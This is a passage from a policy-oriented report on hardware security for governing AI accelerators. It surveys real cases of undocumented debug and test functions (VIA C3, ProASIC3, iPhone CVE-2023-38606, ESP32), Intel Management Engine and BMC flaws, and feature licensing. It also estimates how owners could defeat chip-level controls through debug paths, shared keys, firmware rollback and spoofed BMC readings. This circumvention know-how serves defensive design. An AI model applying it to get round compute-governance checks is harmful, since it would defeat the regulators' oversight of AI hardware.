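Manufacturers have sold chips with undocumented modes and factory test functions still working. Engineers built these for their own use, but someone who finds one can use it to bypass the chip's security. Three well-known cases involve a cheap VIA PC processor, the ProASIC3 chip used in military equipment, and Apple's iPhone.

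### VIA's alternate instruction set

On 9 August 2018, the security researcher Christopher Domas told the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas about a hidden command in some of VIA's C3 processors, which the company had sold since 2001 for low-cost computers. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs* quotes him as saying that the command "isn't supposed to exist, doesn't have a name, and gives you root right away", meaning full control of the operating system.

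x86 PC processors like the C3 separate programs by privilege. The core of the operating system can do anything, while ordinary applications must go through it to access memory, files and devices. The C3 normally translated x86 instructions into simpler ones for an inner core, but it also had a mode in which a program could give the inner core instructions directly, without the usual privilege checks. An attacker had to run a program on the computer but needed no laboratory. The attack was a class break because the same method worked on any C3 with the mode switched on.

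Readers of the news reports soon found the mode in VIA's documentation. A commenter on Hackaday (2019) wrote that an appendix to the C3 datasheet covers the mode, the setting that disables it, and its bypass of normal protection checks. The commenter thought Domas "very much went the long way around". An OSNews reader found the same information in an edition from September 2004, under the name "Alternate Instruction Execution".

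The mode had a name and appeared in a public datasheet, so calling it "hidden" is an exaggeration. But journalists could still report it as a discovery 14 years after that edition. A regulator who requires a manufacturer to document every function will also need somebody to read the documents and notice which entries matter.

The datasheet also makes it hard to say how long the protection lasted. It lasted about 17 years if it ended with Domas's talk, but at most three if it ended when VIA published a description.

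Anyone running a C3 machine could close the hole with the documented setting. One OSNews commenter suggested that VIA had deliberately left the mode on for computers built into other equipment, which would make the finding unsurprising. Another replied that attackers can get their code onto those computers too. Both assumed that the machine's administrator wants the privilege checks to work. Under on-chip governance, the administrator is the adversary and would benefit from a setting that turns the checks off.

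### A test facility in a chip sold as secure

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. The configuration may contain a company's most valuable designs, so a competitor or an enemy who obtains the finished product has good reason to try to read out the configuration. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, Actel designed its ProASIC3 FPGA in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Military and aerospace companies adopted it, and it is in the Boeing 787. Microsemi later took over Actel.

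The ProASIC3 is the closest of the three cases to on-chip governance, because the chip's lock had to work against whoever held the chip. Its marketing called it "virtually unbreakable".

In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs, a London company, reported a way to bypass the ProASIC3's lock. By measuring the chip's physical emissions while it worked, they recovered a secret key to functions that customers did not know about. They reported that an attacker with this key could read out the customer's design, reprogram the chip or destroy it, even if the customer had locked it with their own key.

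An early draft became public by accident on 28 May 2012, and stories spread that China had put a backdoor in American weapons. Skorobogatov correctly says in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the papers never claimed this. But it's easy to see where people got the idea, because the same page reproduces a letter to government officials that opens with British fears of Chinese cyberattacks and then describes the chip as American, military and "manufactured in China".

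Robert Graham, writing on the blog Errata Security (2012), thought Chinese sabotage was highly improbable because adding such a complex function to somebody else's chip design is extremely difficult. He suspected that the company knew about the function and considered it a debug feature. He also suggested that Actel might have bought the debug circuitry from another firm without knowing everything it could do.

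Microsemi's reply appears in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). The company said the researchers were describing an "internal test facility" for initial factory testing and failure analysis, which it disabled in all shipped devices. It said that once a customer had programmed a chip, nobody could enter the facility without that customer's passcode, and that worried customers could choose the highest security setting, which blocks access with any passcode. Microsemi told eeNews Europe that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security".

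If a passcode can open the facility, "locked" seems more accurate than "disabled", and the dispute is about how secure the passcode protection was.

The researchers thought the test facility was poorly protected. They said they extracted the key in one day, and that Microsemi used the same key in all ProASIC3 chips and in three other product families. A customer's passcode protected the facility only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, and the researchers said Microsemi did not tell customers this. The researchers could extract the passcode too, so someone who had the chip could get the design within hours. They also claimed that a physical attack could undo the highest security setting.

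In a second post on Errata Security, Graham called Microsemi's response "as dishonest as Skorobogatov" and said that it avoided the central problem. Microsemi had assured customers that nobody could read the configuration back in any mode, but the researchers had done so. Graham guessed that the chip had several levels of security and that customers were shipping products at a lower level without realising that a higher one existed. That would explain how the researchers could find a backdoor while Microsemi said there was none.

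The public argument never settled which chips were exposed. SecurityWeek asked, as *The Register* had, what kind of device the researchers could have tested if Microsemi checks that the facility is disabled in every chip it ships. Computerwoche reports that Microsemi could not confirm the key extraction because it lacked the researchers' equipment, and that the researchers replied that their patent describes the technique. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface. If so, the two sides agreed on what the function was for, but not on whether an ordinary customer's chip was safe or whether the highest security setting would have made it so.

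The attack appears to have been cheap, judging by Skorobogatov's figures for a related attack that extracts the chip's encryption key. A conventional laboratory set-up costing $50,000 to $100,000 would need about an hour, while the new technique took a hundredth of a second with components costing less than $100. On ENISA's scale, that is a drop from specialised to standard equipment. Quo Vadis Labs was offering the technique commercially, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the improvement. But even the conventional set-up would be a trivial expense for anyone who owns a large AI cluster.

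The lock had been on the market for about seven years when the draft came out. Microsemi could not repair it in chips already sold because the function was in the silicon. Skorobogatov wrote that some protective techniques could make the attack slower and more expensive, but only a new chip design could remove the problem. Microsemi said its next generation of chips would include licensed protections against this kind of measurement.

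Because the chips share a key, extracting it counts towards *F*, the one-off cost of a defeat. The only work left in *c* is getting past each customer's own passcode, if the customer set one up properly.

### Apple's unused registers

In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed a spying campaign against iPhones, which it named Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky had noticed the campaign on its own office Wi-Fi. The Record reports that the campaign had been active since 2019. The Russian government blamed the United States, Apple denied the claims, and Kaspersky did not attribute the campaign to anyone.

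The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious attachment that worked without the victim clicking on anything. They combined four flaws unknown to Apple. Three were in software, but those were not enough because recent iPhones also protect the most sensitive parts of memory in hardware. This protection is meant to hold even after an attacker has taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system.

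Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), the Kaspersky researchers who analysed the attack, found that the attackers bypassed this protection through hardware registers that Apple's firmware never used. Registers are small storage locations that software uses to control a chip's hardware. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-38606. The researchers guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the feature for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included it by mistake.

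The feature accepted data only with a matching check value, and the researchers could not find the formula for it in any firmware they searched. They took the formula for a weak secret code. In January 2024 they added a correction after Hector Martin, a well-known hardware hacker, recognised it as an error-correcting code, a standard way to detect and repair accidental memory errors. This suggested that the feature gave direct access to the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, probably for debugging.

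The corrected account makes the design look less secure. Error correction protects data from accidental errors and isn't designed to stop an attacker. As far as anyone outside Apple knows, the feature's main protection was that people didn't know how to use it.

Nobody has explained how the attackers learned about the feature. Larin and colleagues think the attackers could have worked it out by experiment, but they would have needed to know that the feature existed, which registers controlled it and in what order to use them. Alternatively, somebody may have revealed the information by mistake. The researchers conclude that "sooner or later, all secrets are revealed". That seems the right assumption when designing a chip that will spend years in an adversary's possession, although it is too strong as a general claim because nobody can count the secrets that never came out.

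The attack worked on five generations of iPhone processor, the oldest of which first went on sale in phones in 2018, so about five years passed before anyone outside the operation knew the protection had been defeated. The attackers may have been able to bypass it for much of that time.

Apple fixed the flaw in July 2023, even though the registers were in the silicon. The attackers had to reach the registers through the operating system, so Apple changed the operating system to block access. This put Apple in a much better position than Microsemi, but such a fix works only if the vendor controls the software between the attacker and the hardware, and if owners install the update. Many iPhone owners don't update even though most want protection from spies, and an owner who would benefit from the flaw has no reason to install the fix.

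An expensive discovery like this can later spread among attackers. In March 2026 Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws). According to The Hacker News (2026), Google first saw parts of the kit in early 2025, used by a surveillance company's customer. By July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on compromised Ukrainian websites, and by December criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

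Two of Coruna's exploits targeted flaws used in Operation Triangulation, including the hardware flaw. Kaspersky at first told The Hacker News that it had no evidence of shared code, since other people could have written their own exploits from the published details. After obtaining and decrypting the kit, its researchers concluded in *Coruna* that the kit contains an updated version of the Triangulation exploit and probably descends from the same codebase.

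In November 2026, *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) described criminals spreading exploit kits from the Coruna family and a second family, DarkSword, through online advertisements. Roshan and Stein had linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation since May, with targets in over 47 countries. The criminals did not need to know anything about Apple's caches, because somebody with a great deal of money and skill had paid for that work years earlier. Each new owner of a kit paid only for a copy, which kept working on phones that nobody had updated.

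### When a backdoor turns out to be a test command

Undocumented functions also cause false alarms. In March 2025, researchers from the security company Tarlogic told the RootedCON conference they had found undocumented commands in the ESP32, a wireless chip from the Chinese company Espressif. Paganini (2025), in *Undocumented hidden feature found in Espressif ESP32 microchip*, reported that over a billion devices use the chip. Tarlogic's original press release called the commands a backdoor and warned that attackers could use them to impersonate devices and plant lasting infections in phones, smart locks and medical equipment.

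Espressif (2025) replied within days that these were debug commands for developers. It said nobody could trigger them over Bluetooth, other radio signals or the internet, and that they posed no security risk by themselves. It still promised a software fix to remove them.

Tarlogic replaced the word "backdoor" with "hidden feature", though All3DP's *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove ‘Debug Commands’ Anyway* notes that Tarlogic still thought attackers could exploit the commands. Espressif said that its later chips do not have these particular commands, but All3DP points out that this leaves open whether they have others. The commands are still listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, under MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840*.

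Functions like this are common. Intel's processors have hidden instructions, and CyberInsider lists Broadcom, Cypress and Texas Instruments among the companies whose Bluetooth chips have similar private commands. It also reports the objection of a researcher named Kovah that an undocumented command is a vulnerability only if it violates a specific security model (the product's rules about who may do what).

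Much of the argument over these cases comes from treating "undocumented", "test" and "malicious" as the same accusation. A function is undocumented if the maker left it out of the public manuals. It is a test function if engineers use it to find defects. It is malicious if someone added it to work against the user. The ESP32 commands were undocumented test functions, and nobody has produced evidence of malice. VIA's mode was in the datasheet and could still give an ordinary program control of the computer. In Apple's case, outsiders have had to infer the purpose from how the hardware behaves. Some suspect a deliberate backdoor, but the error-correcting code fits a debugging feature well.

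Kovah's test is the most useful one for on-chip governance. In an ordinary ESP32 product, anyone who can send the commands already controls software on the device, so they gain little. A governed accelerator is supposed to resist an owner with the same control. A debug command that can change the chip's memory would violate this security model, even if the engineer who added it meant no harm.

### What authenticated debug fixes

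The standard remedy is authenticated debug, which keeps the test functions in the chip but makes engineers prove their authorisation. A typical design uses a challenge and a response:

1. The engineer connects to the chip and requests access. The chip replies with its identity and a fresh random number.
2. The engineer sends both to the manufacturer, which checks that this person is allowed to open this chip.
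3. The manufacturer signs them, together with a list of the functions to open.
4. The chip checks the signature and opens those functions, often only until it restarts.

As with Petrie's licences, the random number and the chip's identity stop anyone from reusing an authorisation later or on another chip.

Some designs use a secret password for each chip instead of a signature. Compared with a key that opens four product families, this makes a large difference to an attacker with a fleet. Suppose it takes a day to extract one chip's password. An owner with 100,000 chips and 100 laboratory benches would need

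100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 days

to open them all. That is nearly three years, about as long as O'Gara and colleagues expect an accelerator to last. But if extraction takes an hour, the same benches could finish in six weeks. Individual passwords therefore buy time only while each extraction stays slow. They also have to be truly independent. If the manufacturer calculates every password from one master secret, whoever steals the master secret can open every chip.

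A chip needs only a public key to check signatures, so an attacker learns nothing useful by measuring its emissions. The attacker can still use fault injection to try to make the chip accept a bad signature, or try to obtain the manufacturer's private key.

Authenticated debug works with lifecycle states, and OpenTitan's one-way repair state is among the stricter versions. A lifecycle state stored in fuses also clearly answers the question SecurityWeek asked about ProASIC3. If a chip can attest to its state, as Nvidia's GPUs do with their debug status, a customer or regulator doesn't have to take the vendor's word that it closed the test functions before shipping.

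### Who holds the key, and what it doesn't cover

Someone has to be able to approve the requests, perhaps a few employees at the manufacturer or the staff of repair centres in several countries. These people can make mistakes or take bribes. Any government with power over the manufacturer may also be able to demand access.

The Hacker News cites a TechCrunch report, based on accounts from two former employees, that the American military contractor L3Harris probably designed the Coruna kit. L3Harris's Trenchant division sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. In February 2026 a court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at Trenchant, to a little over seven years in prison for selling eight exploits to a Russian broker for millions of dollars. Nobody has established that Coruna leaked this way, but Williams's crime is a warning by itself, because Trenchant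 presumably guarded its secrets more carefully than a typical repair centre does.

A manufacturer can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve each request and by keeping the signing key in hardware that records every use. A regulator could insist on being one of the approvers. That would stop a manufacturer from secretly unlocking chips for a good customer, but it would also mean that a government official had to approve every serious repair.

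Authenticated debug also protects only the functions the designers put behind it. In the iPhone attack, software reached the debugging feature through ordinary registers, so locking the phone's debug port would not have stopped it. Such a chip could truthfully attest that its debug port was closed while software could still reach the feature. Old test paths are easy to miss, especially in circuitry bought from another company, as Graham suspected had happened at Actel. To find them, reviewers would need the complete design, including the purchased parts, and enough time to check what software can reach.

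The more drastic option is to disable factory testing permanently. Microchip, which bought Microsemi in 2018, now lets its FPGA customers either do this or lock the test mode with a passcode. Microchip's *Factory Test Mode Access Lock* explains that no failure analysis is possible on a device once its test mode is permanently disabled. The company advertises the permanent option among its security features.

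Microchip lets the customer, who has secrets to protect, decide whether to disable the factory test functions. Buyers of governed accelerators would have an incentive to leave them enabled, so the factory would have to disable them before sale. That would hurt everyone, because a manufacturer that can't examine failed chips will struggle to make the next batch more reliable.

A manufacturer might compromise by permanently disabling only the functions that can interfere with the licence check and keeping those that diagnose memory faults or overheating. This seems feasible when the check sits in a single security module. It would probably be much harder with Petrie's thousands of off-switches, because they are mixed with the arithmetic circuits that the factory most needs to test.

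## Management computers: Intel's Management Engine and server board controllers

The security module CNAS proposes would be a small computer inside a larger one, running code that the owner can't change. Most computers with Intel processors already contain something similar. Since 2008, Intel has put its Management Engine in most of its chipsets, the supporting chips around a processor. Outside researchers have been publishing attacks on it for about ten years. AMD's processors have a counterpart, the secure processor. Servers usually also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), which does many of the same jobs, but the owner controls it.

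### What the Management Engine does

The engine has its own processor, memory and boot ROM. According to The Register's *'Unfixable' boot ROM security flaw in millions of Intel chips* (2020), it runs first when someone turns on the computer, starts the main processor and checks the motherboard's firmware. EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote in May 2017 that the engine has direct access to the computer's memory, screen, keyboard and network. It works beneath the operating system, so antivirus software can't monitor it.

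Businesses wanted the Management Engine for remote management. One of its modules, Active Management Technology, lets an IT department see a PC's screen, control the PC and reinstall its operating system over the network. This works even if the operating system has crashed or the PC is off, so a company with thousands of PCs needs far fewer visits from technicians.

The engine also does several jobs that resemble on-chip governance. Intel (2020) lists storing disk encryption keys, supporting remote attestation, protecting films from copying, and controlling who may use the chipset's debug functions. EFF also mentions a system that can locate a stolen laptop and wipe it remotely. Most of these serve the computer's owner. The exception is copy protection, which has to work against the owner, and EFF objected to it for that reason.

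Intel keeps the engine's code secret and signs all of it, so owners can neither read nor replace it. EFF asked Intel to document the engine, let customers audit its code and give them a supported way to turn it off. A regulator could grant the first two requests but would have to refuse the third. A governance module needs code that owners can't replace, but that code doesn't have to be secret, and the designers of flexHEG want theirs to be open to inspection.

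EFF was responding to a flaw, announced on 1 May 2017, that let attackers bypass the password check on the remote management module. It affected only computers where the module had been turned on and set up. Attackers gained the powers of an IT department, which is serious, but they could not run their own code inside the engine, and a way to do that came later in the year.

### A switch made for one customer

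In August 2017, three researchers at Positive Technologies, a Moscow security company, reported an undocumented Intel setting that turns off most of the engine. The setting already existed when EFF believed that there was no way to disable the engine as a whole. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) traces the setting's name to High Assurance Platform, a security framework from the US National Security Agency.

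Intel confirmed the connection. It said that computer makers had asked for the change because one of their customers was evaluating the government programme. Intel had done only limited testing of the change and did not officially support it. Positive Technologies thought it normal for government agencies to want fewer ways into their computers. *Intel Admits Security Flaws Contained in Most PC Chips It Sold* (Pressman, 2017) reports that large companies, including Google, were also planning to disable the engine.

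The setting was harmless in an ordinary PC, whose owner is entitled to turn the engine off, but in a governed accelerator it would let the owner escape the controls entirely. Governments that require licensing will probably want exemptions for their own military and intelligence agencies, and the cheapest way to provide one is a hidden setting in the chip that everybody buys. Anyone who learned about Intel's setting could use it. A safer exemption would be a separate product, or a licence that never expires and is tied to one chip's identity. Both would cost more, but they would keep the exemption out of other people's chips.

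### The flaws of 2017

Intel had also given its engineers a way to debug a computer without opening the case, mainly to diagnose machines that customers had returned. In April 2017, Intel announced that some of its own small PCs did not lock this function properly (Intel, 2017). It rated the risk as moderate because an attacker would need physical access and high privileges. In its *DCI Policy Update* (2018), Intel acknowledged a similar weakness in several families of server processor, which would also require physical access to exploit.

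On 8 November 2017, the researcher Maxim Goryachy announced that he and his colleague Mark Ermolov had "fully functional" debug access to the Management Engine. This access let researchers watch the engine's secret code run. The Register's *Intel's management engine* (2017) reported that the pair gained it through an external port.

Twelve days later, Intel published the results of a security review begun after hearing from outside researchers. The advisory, SA-00086, lists eight flaws in the engine and its server and low-power versions. Intel (2017) warned that an attacker could run code hidden from both the user and the operating system. An attacker could also impersonate the engine, which would undermine the computer's attestation. Impersonation would particularly worry a regulator, because a compromised module could keep reporting that all is well.

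Together, the flaws affected processors from Intel's first Core generation to its eighth. The most serious ones for PCs were in version 11 of the engine's firmware, which came with the sixth generation in 2015 and was first publicly broken about two years later. Two flaws in the remote management module also affected much older versions.

Intel later said that for seven of the eight flaws, the access an attacker needed depended on whether the computer's manufacturer had locked the engine's stored firmware against changes at the end of manufacturing, as Intel recommended. If the firmware was locked, the attacker needed physical access to the memory chip that holds it. If not, control of the operating system was enough. An attacker could use the eighth flaw over a network, but only with a valid administrator's password for the engine.

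These conditions protect most PC owners quite well, because a remote attacker can't physically access the memory chip and usually doesn't have the password. But the owner of a governed accelerator has the machine, the operating system and the password, so they meet every condition in Intel's explanation without doing any research.

Another problem is that Intel designed the lock but left another company to close it before shipping, and the buyer couldn't easily tell whether that company had done so. For a governed accelerator, the chip maker should close the lock itself, and the chip should attest that it is closed. Otherwise a buyer who wants to get around the rules could look for a server maker that sometimes fails to close the lock, or pay one to leave it open.

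Because computer makers customise the engine's firmware, Intel could not send one update to everybody and had to distribute its fixes through them. When Pressman's article first appeared, Intel listed only Lenovo as offering customers a way to install the fix. Intel added Dell and its own products to the list later that day. Pressman warned that some internet-connected devices might never get an update. Intel planned no updates for the oldest affected versions, which it no longer supported.

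If firmware fixes reach owners this unevenly even when the owners want them, a regulator would need something like CNAS's rule that a chip must refuse to run outdated firmware.

### A mistake in the boot ROM

In May 2019 Intel disclosed another flaw in the engine, in an advisory that listed a dozen others. Intel (2019) rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 for severity and said an attacker would need physical access. One of Intel's partners had found it before Positive Technologies reported it.

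The flaw got more attention in March 2020, when Positive Technologies explained that it was in the hardware and the boot ROM. The engine protects its memory from the computer's other components, but this protection is off for less than a thousandth of a second when the engine starts, and a component that an attacker controls can interfere in that time. The researchers said they had noticed this "by simply reading the documentation". The flaw affected chipsets from roughly the previous five years.

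The timing of the flaw matters more than its size. Intel gives every chipset its own random master key at the factory, encrypts it with a second key that a whole family of chipsets shares, and stores the result in fuses. Intel describes what should happen at each start:

1. The boot ROM reads the encrypted master key and decrypts it.
2. It derives other keys from the master key, including those that protect the engine's stored data and its attestation keys. Some of them also depend on the firmware's version number.
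3. It erases the master key and the family key from working memory and locks them away.
4. Only then does it run the engine's replaceable firmware.

This design protects well against flaws in the firmware. If somebody breaks one version, the master key is already out of reach, and the next version derives new keys. Intel's servers can then issue the chip a fresh attestation key. But an attacker who controls the boot ROM acts before step 3, while the secrets are still available. With the master key, the attacker could also work out the keys for later versions, so updating the firmware no longer helps. For copy protection, Intel itself concluded that film companies could no longer trust an affected computer and that there was "no recovery".

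Ermolov told The Register that somebody would extract the shared family key sooner or later, and that "utter chaos will reign", with forged hardware identities and decrypted disks. Intel stressed that the attestation keys at risk are unique to each system. Each chip does have its own keys, but one family key helps protect them all. In the cost formula, finding the family key is part of *F*, the one-off cost, and getting each chip's encrypted key is part of *c*. Ermolov's forecast of chaos depends on *c* being low, which he had not shown.

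The demonstration was also more limited than the headlines suggested. According to Intel, the researchers used a computer whose manufacturer had not completed the final locking steps. Intel told IT Pro that an attacker would need "specialized hardware and physical access" (*Intel 'unable to fix' critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw*).

Intel fixed the mistake in newer chips by having the protection on from the start. It could not change the boot ROM in the older ones, so it released firmware that blocks the known routes to the flaw. Someone with physical access may be able to undo these updates by reinstalling an old version of the firmware that still has the 2017 flaws. Intel has a hardware feature that refuses old versions, but only four of the eight chipset and processor lines in its white paper support it, and on three of those the computer maker had to enable it at the factory. Petrie's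 licensing scheme depends on the same kind of rollback protection, and Intel's experience suggests that a regulator should ask whether it is present and switched on in every chip.

Intel advised its customers to install updates, watch for intrusions and "maintain physical possession of their platform". On-chip governance can't rely on the last precaution, because the adversary will have physical possession of the hardware.

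"Physical access" can also sound more expensive than it is. Suppose a defeat needed an hour of a technician's time for each server, and each server held eight accelerators. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need

100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 hours

of work. Seven technicians could do that in about a year, which would cost the owner of such a fleet very little.

### Reaching the processor's internal code

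The 2017 flaws also let researchers put some of Intel's low-power processors into an internal debug state that Intel calls "Red Unlocked" and normally reserves for its own engineers. *Undocumented x86 instructions to control the CPU at the microarchitecture level* (Ermolov, Sklyarov and Goryachy, 2022) describes using this state to extract the processor's microcode, the internal code that breaks complicated instructions into steps the circuits can carry out. Intel regularly updates microcode to fix bugs.

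Intel encrypts these updates. In 2020 the same researchers extracted the key, so they could read the updates and see what Intel was fixing. TechRadar's *Intel may have just shed its most intimate CPU secrets* noted that attackers might also make their own changes, but that these would disappear when the processor restarted. Intel replied that customers were in no danger. In a statement quoted by SemiWiki, it said it does "not rely on obfuscation of information behind red unlock as a security measure". It also pointed out that the private key for signing updates is not stored in the processor, so being able to read an update doesn't let anyone sign a fake one.

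SemiWiki's writer thought this missed the larger danger, that access to the microcode would help researchers find the next flaw. That is roughly what happened in March 2021, when the researchers announced that they had found two undocumented instructions that can change the microcode. IT Security Guru's *Two vulnerabilities found in Intel Processors* (2021) warned that attackers could use them to take control of the whole system. But CommunityNews's *Two Hidden Instructions Discovered in Intel CPUs Enable Microcode Modification* points out that the instructions work only when the processor is in its debug state. An ordinary program can't use them, whereas VIA's hidden path was open to any program on a machine that had it switched on.

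The instructions are therefore better described as tools for Intel's engineers than as vulnerabilities, and the security of the processor depends on keeping everybody else out of the debug state. Intel (2021) announced in November that, on some Pentium, Celeron and Atom processors, a flaw let somebody with physical access activate test or debug functions while the chip was running. Intel also rated this flaw 7.1 out of 10 and released firmware to address it. Two of its own employees had built a working demonstration, so Intel plainly took the report seriously.

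### An old flaw that keeps producing results

In August 2024 a researcher connected with Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted one of the keys behind SGX, an Intel feature that isolates sensitive software and can attest to it. Intel (2024) called the findings "not surprising". The researcher had physical access to machines that lacked the latest fixes and the recommended locks, and he entered the debug state through flaws dating back as far as 2017. Intel said these flaws opened the debug state on only four product lines, two of which support SGX. It added that the key was still encrypted and, even if decrypted, would work only for that one machine.

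On 31 March 2026 a Positive Technologies researcher claimed to have the key that decrypts it. Intel (2026) repeated its points about physical access, missing updates and missing locks, but not its earlier statement that the key was encrypted. It said the problem was confined to the two product lines, part of which was already too old for basic support, and did not affect its newer confidential-computing technology. It also said it would update its attestation service for the affected processors to refer to a security advisory.

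Intel's reassurance about encryption had held for 19 months. Its other points are still true, and they matter because these processors are cheap and few people would choose them for valuable secrets. This work poses little risk to anyone running an up-to-date server.

But the sequence began with flaws that Intel fixed in 2017, and more than eight years later researchers were still getting new results from machines without the fix. Someone studying a chip needs only one unpatched unit, even though vendors usually consider a flaw closed once a fix is available. What they learn from that unit about secret code, shared keys or debug functions stays useful afterwards. An owner of governed accelerators could likewise buy a few early units, never update them and experiment on them for years without risk to the rest of the fleet. Making the chips refuse to run outdated firmware wouldn't necessarily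 stop this, because a researcher may be able to learn a good deal from a chip that won't do useful work.

Intel can now rely on its attestation service for much of the remaining defence. If a processor's keys are suspect, the service can flag the processor, and whoever is checking can decide not to trust it. A regulator could do the same with an accelerator model, but every honest owner of that model would then need another way to prove compliance.

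### The owner's own management computer

A BMC has powers much like the Management Engine's. It can switch an AI server on and off, update its firmware, read its sensors, control its fans and limit its power use. An administrator can also use it to start the server from a disk image on another computer, and so replace the operating system.

Intel's engine supplies some of this on servers too, including power limits and readings. Intel warned that if somebody compromised the engine, the server might ignore the administrator's power settings and nobody could trust its readings. A BMC raises the same concern about readings, but the administrator already controls it. Large cloud companies often write their own BMC firmware using the open-source project OpenBMC, so they can change what the BMC reports without bypassing any security protection.

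A few suppliers write the BMC firmware for much of the server industry. AMI, one of the largest, sells a product called MegaRAC. In March 2025 AMI published an advisory for CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker get past the BMC's login without a password. It received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who could reach the BMC over a network, or from the server it manages, could take control of the server, install malicious firmware or damage the hardware beyond repair. The affected products included an HPE server that holds eight Nvidia accelerators. Eclypsium, the firmware-security company that reported the flaw, had found a similar way past AMI's login in 2023.

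AMI released a fix with its advisory, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware, and each owner had to install it. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, and CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it.

This was an emergency for data centres, but it would have given the owner of a governed server almost no new access, since the owner already has a password. It matters to governance mainly because an intruder could interfere with an honest company's location checks or monitoring, and a dishonest company could blame its own interference on an intruder. If a server had a known BMC flaw, a regulator would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

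Supermicro, a major maker of AI servers, had a problem closer to the one a regulator would face. Its BMCs are supposed to accept new firmware only if Supermicro has signed it. In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed a flaw, found by Nvidia's security researchers, that let altered firmware pass this check. Binarly, another firmware-security company, then found a way around the fix, as well as a separate flaw that defeated the check even on boards with a hardware root of trust. Supermicro disclosed both in September 2025, as CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, and released new firmware.

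An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to use these flaws, and Supermicro rated them as medium severity. That rating is fair for a company worried about intruders, who would first have to get that access, but it would be far too low if the signature check were meant to restrict the administrator. The failed repair also shows that a patch can leave a flaw usable. An owner who studied the January update carefully could have kept a way in for another eight months.

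### What can safely pass through a BMC

The Management Engine is closed to the computer's owner, and Intel can at least try to keep it that way, but a server's owner controls its BMC. If a governance scheme relies on the BMC to report how much power a server is drawing, which accelerators are installed or whether they have the latest firmware, it depends on the inspected party's own account. Better BMC security doesn't solve this, because the owner would still control a perfectly secure BMC.

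A scheme can still use the BMC to carry messages. The BMC could delay or discard an accelerator's signed reply to a location check, but neither would help the owner, and it can't forge a reply without the accelerator's key. The BMC can likewise carry licences that the accelerator checks itself, and firmware updates if the accelerator verifies their signatures and rejects old versions.

Power and temperature readings are harder to protect. A regulator might use them to estimate how heavily a company is using its accelerators, and they are easy to collect through the BMC. But they would be weak evidence unless they came from sensors inside the accelerator and the accelerator signed them, as it signs its replies to location checks. Even then, an owner could try to fool the sensors. A meter the owner doesn't control, such as the electricity company's, would provide a useful check on total power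 use, but it can't show what any single accelerator is doing.

Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting a guarantee processor in place of a server's BMC module. One advantage is that the owner would no longer have exclusive control of the management functions. But the owner would still need to control the server remotely, so the new module would have to carry out the owner's restart and repair commands while rejecting some requests that affect the governance check. Data-centre staff would also need to be able to replace the module when it fails, which would give them regular opportunities to remove it.

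## Paid features locked in hardware: AMD's secure processor, Tesla and Intel On Demand

Offline licensing for AI chips resembles the existing practice of selling hardware with some functions turned off, then charging the customer to turn them on. Intel has done this with server processors, and Tesla does it with cars. In both cases the customer has the hardware and would save money by bypassing the lock.

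### Intel On Demand

Intel built On Demand into its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors, the first of which went on sale in 2023. The basic capabilities work from the start, and others stay inactive until the customer activates them, according to Lenovo's server manual *Enable Intel On Demand*. Intel offered one-time activation, either at the factory or after purchase, and a pay-per-use version that metered consumption. Most of the optional features were specialised circuits for jobs like moving data and balancing workloads.

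The Linux kernel documentation describes how a licence reaches the processor:

1. Software writes a certificate into the processor's own permanent storage. The processor will use it to check licences.
2. Software then writes the licence for a particular feature.
3. The processor's hardware checks the licence against the certificate.
4. If the licence passes, the processor changes its configuration to enable the feature.

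The operating system only passes the licence files along, so an owner who controls it still can't approve a licence. Petrie's scheme for AI chips works the same way. Lenovo's manual also covers transferring activations, which a governance scheme would need when a chip fails. A regulator would have to make sure that the old chip's licence had ended, so that one licence couldn't activate two chips.

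Intel had an easier job than a regulator would. A one-time activation doesn't expire, so the processor doesn't need a trustworthy meter or record of used licences, which are the hardest parts of Petrie's design. The pay-per-use version did need a meter, but its customers had contracts and expected a bill. Mistakes are also less serious, because a Xeon without a licence still works but lacks some extras, whereas a governed accelerator without one would be useless.

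Intel appears to have ended On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* relays a report from the Linux news site Phoronix that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature, and suggests its unpopularity is the likely reason.

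Intel had tried a similar scheme about 15 years earlier, when it sold codes that unlocked extra cache and another performance feature on a cheap Pentium processor. According to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*, the press was hostile and Intel soon dropped it. The article argues that people who buy hardware expect to be able to use everything in it. Buyers would probably resent a governance licence at least as much, and they would have a reason to prefer any vendor that didn't require one. A government would therefore need to impose the requirement on every vendor it could reach.

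There seems to be no public account of anyone defeating On Demand's lock, and reports of the product's end don't mention it. This is only weak evidence that the lock was strong, because the product was on the market for about three years and its customers were mostly businesses. By breaking the lock, they would have risked their support contracts, and perhaps a lawsuit, for an optional extra that many of them didn't want.

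### Heated seats and a car's identity

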